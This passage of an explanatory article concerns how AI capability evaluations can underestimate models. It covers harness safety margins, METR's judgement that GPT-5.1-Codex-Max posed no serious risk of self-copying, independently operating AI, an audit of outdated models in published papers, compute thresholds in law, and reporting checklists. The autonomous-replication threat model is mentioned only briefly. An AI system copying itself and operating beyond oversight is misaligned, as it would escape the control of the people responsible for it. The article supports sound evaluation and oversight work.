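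METR ran experiments on GPT-4 to inform such margins. OpenAI's further training added 26 points, and METR's own work added 8. These estimates may be too high because METR chose tasks partly on the basis that its agents already had some success on them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. The estimates may be too low for dangerous abilities, because OpenAI had probably done less to improve those, leaving more room for easy gains.

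Results since 2024 differ on how much a better harness helps. METR found no clear benefit in February 2026 from replacing its harnesses with Claude Code or Codex, so a small margin for a better harness may be enough for short software tasks. But changing the harness made a very large difference to Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to remember what it discovers. A single margin for all tasks would be too large for some and too small for others. Another reason to treat high scores as lower bounds is that tests can run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

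Evaluators can check their margins afterwards. In its guidelines, METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and proposes that a second team then try to find one. It also proposes comparing the projected score with the scores agents later achieve. Both checks would make predictions about later improvement testable.

### Developers' policies and later tests

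METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes developers' plans to evaluate models during training and before and after deployment. The 2025 edition lists "full capability elicitation" among the shared elements, meaning that evaluations should not underestimate what a model can do. Another edition covers twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. However, a commitment not to underestimate a model doesn't specify how many weeks of work on a harness are enough, or how large a margin to add.

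METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a judgement about one model can extend to later ones. After testing GPT-5, METR had concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose serious risks from automated AI research or from AI systems that copy themselves and operate independently. METR then tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also considered whether the model's design, training or access to the outside world had changed in ways that mattered for these risks. It concluded that the earlier judgement still held. OpenAI had to approve METR's published account, so the review was not fully independent.

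A model may need retesting after release if someone publishes a much better harness for it or its developer adds lasting memory. If the model is hosted, the developer can add restrictions in response to the result. If the weights are public, a retest can still warn defenders, but the developer can't withdraw the model. The safety margin for an open model therefore has to cover years of improvements that nobody can foresee.

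### What the audit of published papers measured

Many published evaluations don't test the strongest models. Gringras and Salahshoor collected 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested named language models on work in medicine, law, coding, education or science. They compared each paper's strongest model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150.

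The median gap across the 12,668 papers the researchers could score was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's abstract still gives an earlier figure of 10.85 points. Starace repeats that figure and links it to 4,766 papers, but that is the number of papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve, and the median covers many more.

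The estimated size of the gap depends heavily on test dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the test took place, so the researchers assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication for the rest. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median was 3.52 points, but researchers who report dates may also choose newer models, so this figure may not represent the other papers. The finding that the gap is growing, by 4.07 points per year in the main estimate, is more secure because the growth held under every assumption about dates.

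Gringras and Salahshoor's median "publication elicitation gap" measures how old or weak the tested models were. A model has the same index score whether a paper tested it in a plain chat window or in an elaborate harness, so the gap leaves out any further loss from poor tools.

Among the audit's full texts that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% disclosed tool use. About 72% described the prompting strategy, but only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. A language model extracted these details, and humans checked a sample, so small differences between the rates may not mean much. Readers of most papers can't tell how far a score might rise with better tools. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

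### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Tools weaken this measure because they can raise performance while adding little or nothing to the count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, and a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 improves its performance on some task. On that task, the model performs like one trained with

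5 × 3 × 10^24 = 1.5 × 10^25

operations, which is above the threshold, but the law still counts about 3 × 10^24.

No single change to the threshold would account for tools on every task. Toolformer's gains ranged from more than 20 on arithmetic to none on translation, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that the available data were insufficient to forecast such gains well. Lawmakers could correct for tools by lowering the threshold only if every tool multiplied every model's performance in this way by the same factor. With a gain of 5, for example, the threshold would fall to 2 × 10^24.

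Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that how much a model gains from tools still depends on its training. GPT-4 gained far more from MemGPT's memory than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to use their tools at all. But these models differed in more than compute, and smaller models also succeeded in most of Incalmo's simulated network attacks once they had a good library.

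The reply is convincing for a rule that only selects models for closer examination, because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. The reply is much less convincing if regulators treat being below the threshold as evidence that a model is safe. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and its criteria include the tools a model has access to.

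### What to report with a score

A score is much easier to interpret when the report describes the conditions that produced it:

| Condition | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The harness and its version, every tool, and whether the agent could run code | The same model can do much better in one harness than in another |
| Memory | What the agent had saved at the start, what it could save, and how the harness shortened its history | An agent that loses its earlier work may have to repeat it |
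| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time and money, including those for helper models | A strategy may work but not fit within the limit |
| Attempts | The number of runs, and whether the score is an average or the best result | Many attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one |
| Internet access | None, selected sites or the open web, and whether answers were online | An agent may find current facts, or the answers to the test |

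Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that covers the model version, test date, reasoning settings, tools, harness and number of runs. It has no separate item for saved memory or the total budget. They suggest that journals reject submissions that omit the exact model version, the scope of the claim or the reasoning mode, so a paper could meet that minimum without mentioning tools.

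A usable description can still be short. For an invented test, it might be:

```
Model:     exact version, tested 10-14 March 2026, reasoning on
Tools:     Python and a command line, in a simple loop
Memory:    empty at the start; compaction at 150,000 tokens
Budget:    2 million tokens or 4 hours per task
Attempts:  3 per task; score is the average
Internet:  none
Score:     62% of 100 tasks
```

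The 62% figure doesn't cover web search, notes from earlier sessions or longer runs. If any of these becomes available to users and seems likely to help, there is reason to test the model again.
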